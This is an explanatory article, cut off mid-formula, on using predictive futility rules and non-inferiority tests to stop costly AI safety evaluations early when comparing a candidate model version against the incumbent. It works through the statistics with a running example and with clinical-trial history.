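# Stopping costly AI safety evaluations early with predictive futility rules

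## Why would anyone stop a safety evaluation before it is finished?

A futility rule stops a test early when the data so far make a favourable final result unlikely. Medical statisticians developed such rules for clinical trials, and the same reasoning applies when an AI developer tests whether a new version of a model is safe enough to replace the old one. Under a *predictive* futility rule, the developer pauses partway through the test to calculate the chance that the final result will favour the new version, and stops the test if that chance is below a threshold fixed in advance.

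The version now in use is the incumbent, and the version that may replace it is the candidate. No published study seems to have applied the whole procedure to a real safety comparison between the two, although its parts appear in AI evaluation research from 2025 and 2026. The existing evidence comes from clinical trials, from simulations, and from language-model evaluations that stop for other reasons.

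### From prompt to release decision

A safety evaluation starts with a set of prompts that a model ought to refuse or handle with care, such as a request for help breaking into a company's network. Some prompts are fixed texts. Others are red-team attempts, in which a person or another model tries, over one or more turns, to talk the model into misbehaving. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt once and give a harmful answer the next time. Evaluators therefore often collect several responses to each prompt. A judge then marks every response as harmful or acceptable. The judge may be a person, but is usually a second model with scoring instructions because there are thousands of responses to read. The harm rate is the share of prompts on which a version gives a response scored as harmful, and the developer compares the two versions' harm rates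 when deciding whether to release the candidate.

In practice, a safety evaluation is a battery of tests. One of Anthropic's 2026 system cards (safety reports that accompany a release) covers single harmful requests, longer conversations, attacks on agents by outside red-teamers and a live bug bounty. It also covers benign requests, because a model that refused everything would have a harm rate of zero but be useless. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that its candidate, GPT-6 Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards) on cyberattacks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also does regression testing, which means checking that jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods no longer work on the new version.

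Evaluators hardly need statistics to see a gap of more than 30 percentage points. Close cases are harder, and the running example is one of them. A developer plans to run 1,000 prompts through each version. The incumbent's harm rate is 5%, and the developer will accept a candidate only if its harm rate is less than 3 percentage points higher, a limit known as the margin. The developer will check the results once before the end, after 400 prompts per version. At a true rate of 5%, the incumbent should give about 50 harmful responses in 1,000, but chance alone will often move that count between 37 and 63. After 400 prompts, the expected count is 20 and the usual range is 12 to 28, or 3% to 7%. Variation that large can mask a real 3-point difference, which is why evaluators want so many prompts.

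### Where the money and time go

An evaluation's total number of model calls is the number of tasks multiplied by the items per task and the repetitions per item. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on the stopping software optstop, gives the example of a suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 items each and five repetitions per item. Running that suite on a single model takes one million calls, and testing a second version for comparison adds more.

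Testing a model costs more when it acts as an agent than when it gives short answers to short questions, because an agent may work through dozens of steps with tools, and each step needs at least one more call to the model. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports costs from $64 to $2,270 for one pass over five software and assistant benchmarks with three frontier models. A team that is tuning an agent may make dozens of such passes in one development cycle. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight benchmarks at roughly $800. These evaluations also take time. In *Video2World* (2026), testing nine methods on 222 tasks took 1,044 hours of agent running time and about $9,700 in model fees. These are mostly capability tests, but agentic safety tests work the same way.

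Repeated runs and grading add to the cost. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that tests agents under common conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or less than $2 a run. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running everything eight times, to get some measure of reliability, would bring the total to about $320,000. The same article also covers PaperBench, where an agent tries to replicate 20 research papers. The agent's work costs about $8,000, and grading by a small judge model adds $1,320. A stronger judge would raise the grading cost to about $830 a paper, or $16,600 in all, which is about twice the cost of the agent's work.

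*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost of benchmarking was rising even as inference became cheaper. One reason is that harder tasks need longer runs. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, around 8% of the tasks in a cybersecurity suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, so an evaluator who caps each run to save money may miss what the model can do. A futility rule instead saves money by reducing the number of runs, leaving each one at full length. All these dollar figures deserve some caution, though. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) describes a run with a published cost of $489.29 and a reconstructed cost of $41.76, a discrepancy caused by how the accounts handled cached prompts.

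Human attackers are slower than automated ones and must be paid. For *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 remote workers tried to break a small OpenAI model and a retrained version of it, for a bounty that was usually $510 per combination of system and task type. They succeeded on 36% of tasks against the original, averaging 33 attempts per task, and on 12% against the retrained version, averaging 52. The more robust model therefore took more work to test and yielded fewer successes, and the same should be true of most safety tests of improving models. These workers were not specialists, and public totals for the hours and fees of expert red-teamers are hard to find. The manual exercises surveyed in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) range from fewer than 100 people to more than 1,000. The $25,000 that OpenAI offered outsiders for jailbreaks of GPT-5.5's biology safeguards,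 reported in Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT 5.5 and 5.5 Pro launch with $25,000 bounty*, gives some idea of the price.

The most expensive evaluations measure what ordinary people can do with a model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use language models and half had only the internet. At full attendance, the sessions would take nearly 24,000 hours of participants' time. A researcher who helped run the trial wrote in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people's dedicated work for over a year. Smaller studies can also be slow. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten of the participants worked through written tasks over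 two months.

Such a study is also hard to repeat on the next version. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners about 16 studies with a median of 110 participants, and the practitioners pointed out that every rerun means recruiting new people. Futility stopping suits these studies poorly in one respect. Most of the cost of the biology trial was fixed, according to METR, and all the participants started together, so stopping halfway would have recovered only part of the money. A prompt test is nearly the opposite, since the developer pays for most of it call by call.

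Saving time may matter more than saving money. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release, and four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running, as METR notes. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that some tests now use hundreds of millions of tokens, while faster release cycles leave evaluators less time to run them. A developer that learns on the second day that a candidate will probably fail can spend the rest of the week fixing it.

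### The statistical vocabulary

The null hypothesis is the claim that a test is designed to reject. In the running example, it is that the candidate's harm rate is at least 3 points higher than the incumbent's. This puts the burden of proof on the candidate, and statisticians call such a test a non-inferiority test. If the test rejects the null hypothesis, the developer certifies the candidate.

A Type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. Here it means certifying a candidate that is worse by the margin or more, such as one with a true harm rate of 8%, and is also called false certification. A Type II error is failing to certify an acceptable candidate because the data looked worse by chance.

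Power is the probability that the test will certify a candidate that is actually acceptable by a stated margin. Designers of clinical trials aim for 80% to 90% or higher. The biology trial had too little power. Only 4 of 77 people with language models and 5 of 76 without them completed the main sequence of tasks, so Hong and colleagues could say only that access to the models multiplied the chance of success by between 0.24 and 2.62, which could mean a large hindrance or a large help.

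A prior is a probability distribution that describes what the developer believes about the difference between the versions before the test begins. If the last ten small updates barely changed the harm rate, a sensible prior for the eleventh puts most of the probability near zero. The posterior is that distribution updated with the test results. A run of harmful responses from the candidate, for example, shifts probability towards a larger difference.

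An interim look is an analysis that the developer makes before it has run all the planned prompts, in this case after 400 of the 1,000. Repeated looks make a false claim of success more likely only if the developer is prepared to declare success at the first good result, because a fluctuating statistic has another chance to cross the threshold at each look. In the Coronary Drug Project, a large American trial that began in 1966, the difference between the drug clofibrate and a placebo met the conventional standard for a benefit several times during the trial but was near zero at the end.

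### Four grounds for stopping

Suppose the incumbent has given 20 harmful responses at the interim look, which is the 5% the developer expected. The developer's options then depend on the candidate's count and on what the developer wanted from the test.

If the candidate has given only 8 harmful responses, its harm rate is 3 points below the incumbent's, and the developer can stop because success is already shown. Stopping for success most needs protection against repeated looks, since it ends in a release. If the candidate has given 60 harmful responses, a rate of 15%, harm is already shown, because a gap of 10 points is too large to be plausibly due to luck when the margin is 3.

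Some evaluators stop because the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. Pilditch's optstop software stops sampling once the credible interval (the range that holds the true value with a stated probability, such as 97%) is narrower than a chosen width. This suits an evaluator who wants to publish a score, but it can mislead one who has to choose between two versions. With 20 harmful responses in 400 prompts, a 97% interval runs from roughly 2.6% to 7.4%, which is narrow enough for a target width of 5 points. If both versions have given 20 harmful responses in 400 prompts, the difference between them is still uncertain by about 3.3 points in either direction, which is more than the margin.

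The remaining reason to stop is futility, which applies to intermediate results. Suppose the candidate has given 32 harmful responses, or 8%. The observed gap equals the 3-point margin, but the uncertainty is wide enough that the true gap could be zero, so the developer can't conclude that the candidate is unsafe. Certification, however, requires a final gap clearly below 3 points, and the gap is 3 points after 40% of the data. The last 600 prompts per version would have to go much better than the first 400. The developer can stop because success has become unlikely, but it accepts the risk of a false stop, which is halting the test of a candidate that is actually acceptable.

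### Where the idea came from

Futility monitoring developed in medicine, where continuing a hopeless trial means giving patients a treatment that will not help them and may hurt them. DeMets (2006), in *Futility approaches to interim monitoring by data monitoring committees*, traces it to the Greenberg Report, commissioned by the US National Institutes of Health in the late 1960s. The report recommended that investigators end a trial early if it could no longer meet its goal. It also suggested that independent panels of experts, now called data monitoring committees, review the results as they came in. The Coronary Drug Project was among the earliest trials to calculate the chance of success. Its statisticians used simulations to estimate how likely a treatment with poor interim results was to show a benefit by the end, and the investigators closed several arms of the trial.

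CONSENSUS-II is a fairly clear example of stopping a trial that was unlikely to show a benefit. It tested whether an early injection of enalapril would reduce deaths after a heart attack. At six months, 11% of the treated patients had died, against 10.2% on placebo, and the committee recommended stopping because a benefit was all but ruled out. But the ISIS trial of another heart drug, atenolol, in about 16,000 patients, shows how stopping early could miss a real benefit. Early on, the patients who took the drug were doing worse, by a difference close to statistical significance. The committee let the trial continue, partly because so few deaths had occurred, and the trial ended with a significant 15% reduction in mortality. DeMets notes that such reversals are uncommon, but that is little reassurance to a committee that has to decide on early data.

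In the VEST trial of vesnarinone, a heart failure drug, the committee kept the trial running despite good reason to think it futile. By the halfway point, the chance of showing a benefit was about 3%, even assuming the drug worked as well as its designers had hoped. But vesnarinone seemed to improve patients' quality of life, so doctors might still have wanted it if it merely failed to extend life. The committee needed to know whether the drug shortened life, and stopping for futility would not have answered that question. The completed trial showed that vesnarinone increased mortality.

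## What would show that a new version is no less safe than the old one?

No finite test can show that two versions have exactly the same harm rate, which is why a non-inferiority test allows for a margin. If $p_I$ is the incumbent's true harm rate and $p_C$ is the candidate's, the hypotheses in the running example are

$$H_0: p_C - p_I \ge 0.03 \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_1: p_C - p_I < 0.03.$$

To certify the candidate, the developer has to reject the null hypothesis, $H_0$. Most familiar significance tests assume there is no difference, and an evaluator who collects too little data will usually fail to find one. In a non-inferiority test, too little data leads to a failed certification, so a developer who wants to release the candidate has a reason to collect enough.

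### The design of the example

The developer draws 2,000 prompts at random from one pool and runs 1,000 of them through each version. It accepts a 2.5% risk of false certification, which statisticians call a one-sided level of 2.5%. At the end, it subtracts the incumbent's observed harm rate from the candidate's. This observed gap will differ from the true gap by chance, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. If both true harm rates are 5%, the standard error is

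$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1000} + \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1000}} \approx 0.00975,$$

or slightly less than 1 percentage point. The 3-point margin is therefore 3.08 standard errors wide.

The developer adds 1.96 standard errors to the observed gap. The sum is an upper confidence bound, which falls below the true gap in 2.5% of tests. The developer certifies the candidate if this bound is below 3 points, which requires an observed gap of less than about 1.1 points. If the incumbent gives 50 harmful responses, the candidate can give at most 60 and still pass.

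If the two versions are equally safe, the observed gap varies around zero. The developer certifies the candidate whenever the gap is less than 1.12 standard errors above zero (3.08 minus 1.96). Under the normal distribution, this happens about 87% of the time, which is the test's power, and the candidate fails by chance about one time in eight.

For other candidates, the power is about 99% if the true harm rate is 4%, 50% if it is 6%, and 15% if it is 7%. A candidate at 7% is inside the margin, but it will usually fail because 1,000 prompts are too few to tell 7% from 8%.

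The standard error of 0.00975 is for planning. If the candidate's true rate is 8%, the standard error is closer to 0.011, and a developer who kept using the planning figure would falsely certify that candidate about 4% of the time. Recalculating the standard error from the final results brings that risk back to roughly 2.5%.

### Three release rules

The developer could apply less demanding release rules to the same 2,000 responses. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) contrasts three rules. Under the point-estimate rule, the developer releases the candidate if the observed gap is within the margin, regardless of uncertainty. Under the no-detected-harm rule, it subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed gap and holds the candidate back only if the result is still above the margin. Under the non-inferiority rule,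 it adds the 1.96 standard errors, as in the example.

The no-detected-harm and non-inferiority rules differ only by a plus or minus sign, but they lead to very different release decisions. The table shows the chance of release in the running example, where the incumbent's true harm rate is 5%.

| Release rule | Candidate's true rate 5% | Candidate's true rate 8% | Candidate's true rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
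| Point estimate | 99.9% | 50% | 4% |
| No detected harm | over 99.9% | 97.5% | 60% |
| Non-inferiority | 87% | 2.5% | under 0.1% |

A developer using the no-detected-harm rule would, more often than not, release a candidate with twice the incumbent's harm rate. The rule does protect against holding back a good candidate by mistake. That is a sensible priority when someone has to justify blocking a release, but the wrong one for certifying safety.

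In practice, evaluators often apply the no-detected-harm rule with a margin of zero, so they object to any statistically significant increase. This version is stricter, but a worse candidate is still more likely to pass when the test is smaller. The rule misses a candidate that is 3 points worse about 22% of the time with 1,000 prompts per version, and about 77% of the time with 200. Under the non-inferiority rule, the risk of certifying that candidate stays near 2.5% at both sizes. The smaller test instead reduces the power, which is the chance that a good candidate passes, from 87% to 28%.

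### When every category has to pass

A single harm rate can hide a problem in one part of the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model was broadly comparable to its predecessor on the company's standard safety evaluations. Within the multi-turn tests, though, it improved in conversations about biological weapons and got worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. To catch such problems, Zhang and colleagues divide the test into slices, such as categories of request or languages, and set a tolerance for each in advance. If the candidate fails on any slice, the developer keeps the incumbent.

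Zhang and colleagues compared the release rules on simulated scores. Each slice had 512 examples, and the candidate scored either 0.2 higher or 0.2 lower than the incumbent on each example. The tolerance was an average drop of 0.02 on any slice. In the harmful scenario, the candidate's average score dropped by 0.022 on one slice and improved by 0.08 on all the others, so every release was an error. The researchers ran 20,000 trials of each setting, aiming for an error rate of at most 5%.

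| Release rule | Harmful releases, 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The no-detected-harm rule got worse with more slices because evaluators commonly correct for running many tests. An evaluator who runs 32 tests for harm will get some false alarms, so the correction divides the 5% error level by 32. Each test then requires much stronger evidence, which makes the one bad slice even harder to flag.

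The 99.7% figure comes from a difficult case, since the bad slice was only 0.002 beyond its tolerance and 512 examples were unlikely to reveal so small a breach. A larger breach gives a less extreme result. Zhang and colleagues also calculated release rates for a true drop of 0.20, a tolerance of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.10. The no-detected-harm rule led to release 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority rule 0.08% of the time.

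The non-inferiority rule can test each slice at the full 5% error level, however many slices there are. A harmful candidate is one that breaches the tolerance on at least one slice. It has at most a 5% chance of passing the test on that slice, and having to pass the other slices as well can only make release less likely. This holds even if results on different slices are correlated. However, it applies only to a single candidate chosen before the test. A developer who tries many candidates on the same prompts needs a further correction.

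However, a good candidate now has more chances to fail. Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate that was slightly better than the incumbent on every slice. With 512 examples per slice, it passed 96% of the time with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. Dividing the error level would have lowered the pass rate to 16% for eight slices and practically zero for 32. With 2,048 examples per slice, the candidate passed essentially every time. The pass rate also rose when the slices tended to pass or fail together, and it returned to 96% for 32 slices when they shared all their random variation.

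The running example would have the same problem. If the developer tested eight independent categories with 1,000 prompts per version in each, and the two versions were equally safe in every one, the candidate would pass all eight only about 32% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also tried their procedure on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with each digit as a slice and a tolerance of 3 points. No candidate passed in any of the ten runs, even when further training had raised average accuracy. Each slice had only about 36 examples, and the confidence bound, which is valid for any distribution of scores, left an uncertainty of about 41 points. Getting below 3 points would have taken roughly 6,700 examples per slice. The running example needs fewer because harmful responses are rare, so the results vary less than in the worst case that such a bound has to cover. However, the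 evidence for the whole procedure is mainly synthetic, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that developers could certify language-model upgrades on a realistic budget.

### What system cards report

Several system cards from 2026 describe regressions in terms that match the no-detected-harm rule with a margin of zero. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that on tests of disallowed content, "regressions are not statistically significant" for most categories. The share of responses that did not break OpenAI's policies fell from 1.000 for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 0.925 for GPT-5.5 on extremism, and from 0.987 to 0.959 on self-harm. Whether such drops are significant depends heavily on the number of prompts. In a category with 40 prompts, a fall from 40 safe responses to 37 would not be significant at any usual level, even though the harm rate had risen by 7.5 percentage points.

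OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar remark about a regression on hateful content in image tests. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5.5's election-integrity results as slightly lower than its predecessor's "but within the margin of error". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* reports safety changes from Gemini 3 Pro as single figures, such as +0.10% for text, with improvements in green and regressions in red. This presentation is closer to the point-estimate rule.

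OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the test behind such a statement in more detail. OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write the last reply, and compared the rate of disallowed content with the rate in a similar simulation for GPT-5.5. It used a two-sided Fisher exact test (a test for comparing two proportions) at a level of 0.1, with no correction for the number of categories. Both choices make the test more likely to flag an increase, which is appropriate for safety. But an unflagged category may still have got worse by an amount too small for the test to detect.

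These statements report results, and a company may have other grounds for a release. When the Fisher test did flag an increase in disallowed sexual content, OpenAI judged that the absolute rate was low enough to meet its safety bar. That is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. A margin is meant to set that limit, but it has to be chosen before the results come in.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call for such limits in studies of how much a model helps people to cause harm. They want researchers to stop reporting "no significant difference" and instead use equivalence tests, which require evidence that the effect lies within bounds chosen in advance for policy reasons. An equivalence test has a limit on both sides, while a non-inferiority test has one only on the harmful side.

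*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) used an equivalence test with limits of 3 points to find out whether speculative decoding makes a model's answers less safe. Speculative decoding speeds up a model by having a smaller one draft text for it to check. Of 27 comparisons, 25 passed. The other two were tests of general knowledge where both methods had identical scores at the top of the scale, and the usual formula for a confidence interval doesn't work in that case. The paper is an independent preprint, and it compares two ways of running the same model. Two versions of a model would normally differ much more.

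### Choosing the margin

The developer has to set the margin before the test, because anyone who has seen the results can pick a margin that the candidate passes. Zhang and colleagues recommend basing it on what a decline would mean in the application rather than on how uncertain the candidate's results are. In the running example, the developer has to decide whether users and the public could tolerate almost 30 additional harmful responses per 1,000 prompts of this kind. Most people would tolerate a larger increase in mild insults than in instructions for making a nerve agent.

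A loose margin saves the developer money because the number of prompts needed for a given power is proportional to the inverse square of the margin. The 1,000 prompts per version become 4,000 if the margin is 1.5 points and 9,000 if it is 1 point. The additional harm that a loose margin allows falls on users, and on people who never use the product but may be targeted by someone who does. But a tight margin keeps the incumbent in service for longer, so users go without whatever the candidate does better, which may include refusing other kinds of harmful request.

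Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so they recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. Their advice is for tests whose null hypothesis is no effect, where missing a harm is a Type II error. In a non-inferiority test, releasing a harmful model is a Type I error, so the same priorities would favour a strict limit on Type I errors and a small margin, even if more good candidates fail.

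A margin in percentage points makes little sense for rare harms. The increase OpenAI found for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, was 40% in relative terms but only 0.02 points. With a 3-point margin, the rate could have risen sixtyfold and still been acceptable. The developer could set the margin as a ratio or choose a much smaller number of points, but either would require a very large sample. It would need about 240,000 replies from each version to rule out an increase of 0.02 points from a base of 0.05%, with the same error level and power as in the running example.

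Small losses can also add up over several releases, because each certified candidate becomes the next incumbent. Four successive versions, each 1 point worse than the last, would raise the harm rate from 5% to 9%, though no single step would come near the 3-point margin. The first would have an even chance of passing. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every candidate with one fixed older version, or setting a limit on the total decline, but they tested neither.

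### Running both versions on the same prompts

With separate prompts, part of the observed gap comes from the draw. Some prompts are hard for any model, and if the candidate happens to get more of them, it will look less safe than it is. Running both versions on the same prompts removes this source of error. For each prompt, let $X_C$ be 1 if the candidate's response is harmful and 0 if it is not, and define $X_I$ in the same way for the incumbent. The variance of the difference is

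$$\mathrm{Var}(X_C - X_I) = \mathrm{Var}(X_C) + \mathrm{Var}(X_I) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_C, X_I).$$

The covariance is positive if the two versions tend to fail on the same prompts, as successive versions of one model probably will. Suppose each version gives 50 harmful responses to the same 1,000 prompts, and both respond harmfully to 26 of them. The correlation between the versions' results is then about 0.5, the standard error falls from 0.00975 to about 0.0069, and the power rises from 87% to 99%. The developer could instead keep the power at 87% with only 500 prompts, halving the number of model calls.

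In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that testing both models on the same prompts cut the number of prompts required by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39. These were accuracy tests, where models get many of the same questions wrong. Their failures may overlap less when harmful responses are rare and partly random.

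Kotawala also found a mistake that is easy to make when planning such tests. Some standard calculators give the number of prompts for two separate groups, and a user may adjust it for pairing by multiplying by one minus the correlation. With three of the five formulas and tools that Kotawala checked, the result is about half the correct number. For two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this shortcut gives 515 prompts when the test needs 1,028.

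Pairing helps most when the versions behave consistently. Kadadekar's comparison was close to ideal, because 91% of the outputs under strict checking were identical byte for byte, and only 10 of 2,859 pairs differed in whether the response counted as safe. Open conversation is far less stable. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) reran an unchanged model with its requests grouped into different batches, and 11% to 21% of its chat responses changed in substance. Red-teaming with live attackers is even harder to pair because the conversations diverge after the first reply.

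Paired results also show changes in individual answers that largely cancel out in the average. Usama and Qadir retrained models on medical or legal material and then tested them on multiple-choice questions from other fields. Overall accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points, but 7% to 13% of the answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A candidate could similarly match the incumbent's 5% harm rate while failing on mostly different prompts, including some that the incumbent had always refused. Certifying the candidate would be correct based on the harm rate, but the developer might still want to look at the new failures before release.

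The running example uses separate prompts for each version because the standard error then depends only on the harm rates and the number of prompts. To plan a paired test, the developer would also have to guess how strongly the two versions' failures are correlated. Both designs assume that each prompt provides independent evidence, which is doubtful if many prompts are variations on one template.

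## How is the chance of eventual success calculated partway through?

At the interim look, each version has answered 400 prompts. The candidate has given 28 harmful responses (7%) and the incumbent 20 (5%), an observed gap of 2 percentage points. This is within the 3-point margin, but the developer will certify the candidate only if it gives at most 10 more harmful responses than the incumbent over all 1,000 prompts. The candidate has already given 8 more, so it can give at most 2 more than the incumbent over the remaining 600 prompts per version.

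The chance of eventual success depends on the true difference between the two versions, which nobody knows. Conditional power assumes a value for that difference. Predictive power averages over the values that are plausible given the data. Predictive probability, as Bayesian statisticians use the term, also averages over these values, but the final test is based on a posterior distribution.

### Conditional power

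Let $d$ be the true difference in harm rates, $p_C - p_I$. The interim statistic $Z$ is the distance from the observed gap to the margin, measured in standard errors. After 400 prompts per version, the planned standard error is 1.54 points, so

$$Z = \frac{0.03 - 0.02}{0.0154} \approx 0.65.$$

At the end, the developer certifies the candidate if the same statistic, calculated from all the data, is above 1.96. The final gap is a weighted average of the gap in the first 400 prompts and the gap in the last 600, so the final statistic splits into two parts:

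$$Z_{\text{final}} = \sqrt{t}\,Z + \sqrt{1-t}\,Z_{\text{rest}}.$$

The information fraction $t$ is the share of the planned statistical information already collected, 0.4 in the example. $Z_{\text{rest}}$ is the statistic for the last 600 prompts alone. Kundu, Samanta and Mondal (2021), in *Conditional power, predictive power and probability of success in clinical trials*, derive their formulas from this split. The contribution from the data already collected, $\sqrt{t}\,Z$, is called the B-value and is 0.41 here. The remaining prompts have to contribute at least 1.55 for the total to reach 1.96.

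The results from the remaining prompts are independent of the earlier results, provided that the prompts are run in random order. A developer that ran all its prompts about cyberattacks first and all those about self-harm last could not use the early results to predict the later ones. The formulas also assume that prompts don't tend to fail together.

If the true difference is $d$, the remaining contribution follows a normal distribution with mean $(1-t)(0.03-d)/k$ and variance $1-t$, where $k$ is the standard error of the complete test, 0.00975. Conditional power is the probability that the total exceeds 1.96:

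$$CP(d) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{t}\,Z + (1-t)\dfrac{0.03-d}{k} - 1.96}{\sqrt{1-t}}\right).$$

$\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

The developer planned the test assuming that the two versions are equally safe. If so, $d$ is zero, the remaining prompts should add about 1.85, and the expected total is 2.26, which is 0.30 more than is required for success. Dividing 0.30 by $\sqrt{0.6}$ gives 0.38, which corresponds to a conditional power of 65%. If the candidate is instead worse by the full 3 points, the remaining prompts should add nothing, and conditional power is 2%.

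Trial statisticians began with these two assumptions. In 1982, *An aid to data monitoring in long-term clinical trials* recommended monitoring a trial by the probability of its final result, given the data so far and a stated hypothesis. Lan, Simon and Halperin (1982) had suggested stopping rules based on such probabilities in *Stochastically curtailed tests in long-term clinical trials*. Their rules used the probability under the null hypothesis to decide whether to reject the null early, and the probability under the alternative to decide whether to accept the null early. The 3% chance of success in the VEST trial was a conditional power under the alternative.

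A developer could instead assume that the observed trend will continue, so that $d$ is 2 points. The formula then simplifies to

$$CP(\text{trend}) = \Phi\left(\frac{Z/\sqrt{t} - 1.96}{\sqrt{1-t}}\right),$$

which gives 11%. *Conditional Power and Friends* (2020) calls this version "observed" conditional power, and the version based on a planned value "assumed" conditional power. Published reports don't always make clear which one they use, although here one is six times the other.

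Neither assumption is satisfactory. Assuming no difference ignores the interim results when predicting results on the remaining prompts, even though a gap of 2 points or more would occur only about 10% of the time if the versions were equally safe. Assuming a difference of exactly 2 points treats the estimate as certain, although its standard error is 1.54 points.

### Predictive power

Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Blackburn (1986) argued in *Monitoring clinical trials* that statisticians should average conditional power over a posterior distribution, which describes their current beliefs about the unknown difference. If the developer starts with a flat prior, which favours no value of the difference over any other, the posterior after 400 prompts is normal, with a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 1.54 points.

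The average is higher than the 11% for the observed trend because conditional power rises more if the true difference is smaller than observed than it falls if the true difference is larger. If the candidate was unlucky in the first 400 prompts and the true difference is one standard error smaller, or about 0.5 points, conditional power is 51%, about 40 percentage points above the 11% forecast. If the candidate was lucky and the true difference is one standard error larger, or about 3.5 points, conditional power is 1%, about 10 percentage points below the forecast.

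There is a formula for the whole average. The expected contribution of the remaining prompts is the same as under the observed trend, but its variance is larger because the true difference is uncertain. The randomness of the remaining responses contributes $1-t$ to the variance, and the uncertainty about the difference adds $(1-t)^2/t$. These sum to $(1-t)/t$, so

$$PP = \Phi\left(\frac{Z/\sqrt{t} - 1.96}{\sqrt{(1-t)/t}}\right).$$

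In the example, the two variances are 0.6 and 0.9, so the developer's uncertainty about the true difference contributes more variance than random variation in the last 600 prompts. Predictive power is $\Phi(-0.76)$, or 22%. *Power Calculations for Replication Studies* (2020) gives an equivalent formula for scientists partway through repeating an earlier experiment.

Predictive power with a flat prior is always closer to 50% than conditional power under the observed trend, so a developer who uses the same threshold for both will find it harder to stop with predictive power, as Kundu and colleagues point out. *Futility analyses for the MCP-Mod methodology based on longitudinal models* (2024) likewise warns that a cut-off means something different for each measure. The names add to the confusion. According to Kundu and colleagues, the literature also calls predictive power the "predictive power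 of success", "Bayesian predictive power" and the "probability of study success".

The measures converge as the test goes on. The table shows what they would be if the developer observed the same 2-point gap at an earlier or later look.

| Prompts per version | Conditional power, no true difference | Conditional power, observed trend | Predictive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 79% | 15% | 32% |
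| 400 | 65% | 11% | 22% |
| 600 | 43% | 7% | 13% |
| 800 | 12% | 2% | 3% |

After 200 prompts, the candidate has given four more harmful responses than the incumbent, and it could still succeed or fail. After 800, it has given 16 more than the incumbent, so to succeed it would have to give at least six fewer than the incumbent over the last 200 prompts. Even a candidate that is as safe as the incumbent would rarely do that.

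These figures all use the planned standard error. If the developer recalculates it from the interim results, it rises to 1.68 points because the candidate's observed harm rate is 7% rather than 5%. $Z$ then falls to 0.60 and predictive power to 20%. The change is small here but would matter more if the incumbent's harm rate had been very different from the planned rate.

### A safe candidate can still have poor prospects

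Predictive power can be much lower than the probability that the candidate is acceptable. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that the true difference is below the 3-point margin is $\Phi(0.65)$, or 74%, but the candidate has only a 22% chance of being certified.

The two figures are compatible because certification requires strong evidence, which a candidate only slightly inside the margin will usually fail to provide. A developer that stops here has learned only that the planned test is unlikely to certify the candidate. The candidate may still be safe, so the developer might reasonably plan a larger test.

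### An exact calculation for one version

The normal formulas work well when both versions have given a fair number of harmful responses, but they are unreliable when harmful responses are very rare. If neither version has given any, the standard error estimated from the data is zero, which would imply no uncertainty. The alternative is to work with the counts themselves.

For example, a much smaller test might give a single version ten prompts and pass it if at most two of its responses are harmful. If the version has given one harmful response after six prompts, it will pass as long as at most one of its remaining four responses is harmful.

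The developer starts with a uniform prior, under which every harm rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. This is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1. Beta distributions are convenient for rates because they can be updated just by counting. Each harmful response adds 1 to the first parameter, and each acceptable response adds 1 to the second. After one harmful response and five acceptable ones, the posterior is Beta(2, 6), with a mean of 25%.

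The number of harmful responses among the next four prompts, $Y$, then follows a beta-binomial distribution. This is a binomial distribution averaged over the possible harm rates. In general, with a Beta($a$, $b$) posterior and $m$ prompts left,

$$P(Y=y) = \binom{m}{y}\frac{B(a+y,\; b+m-y)}{B(a,b)},$$

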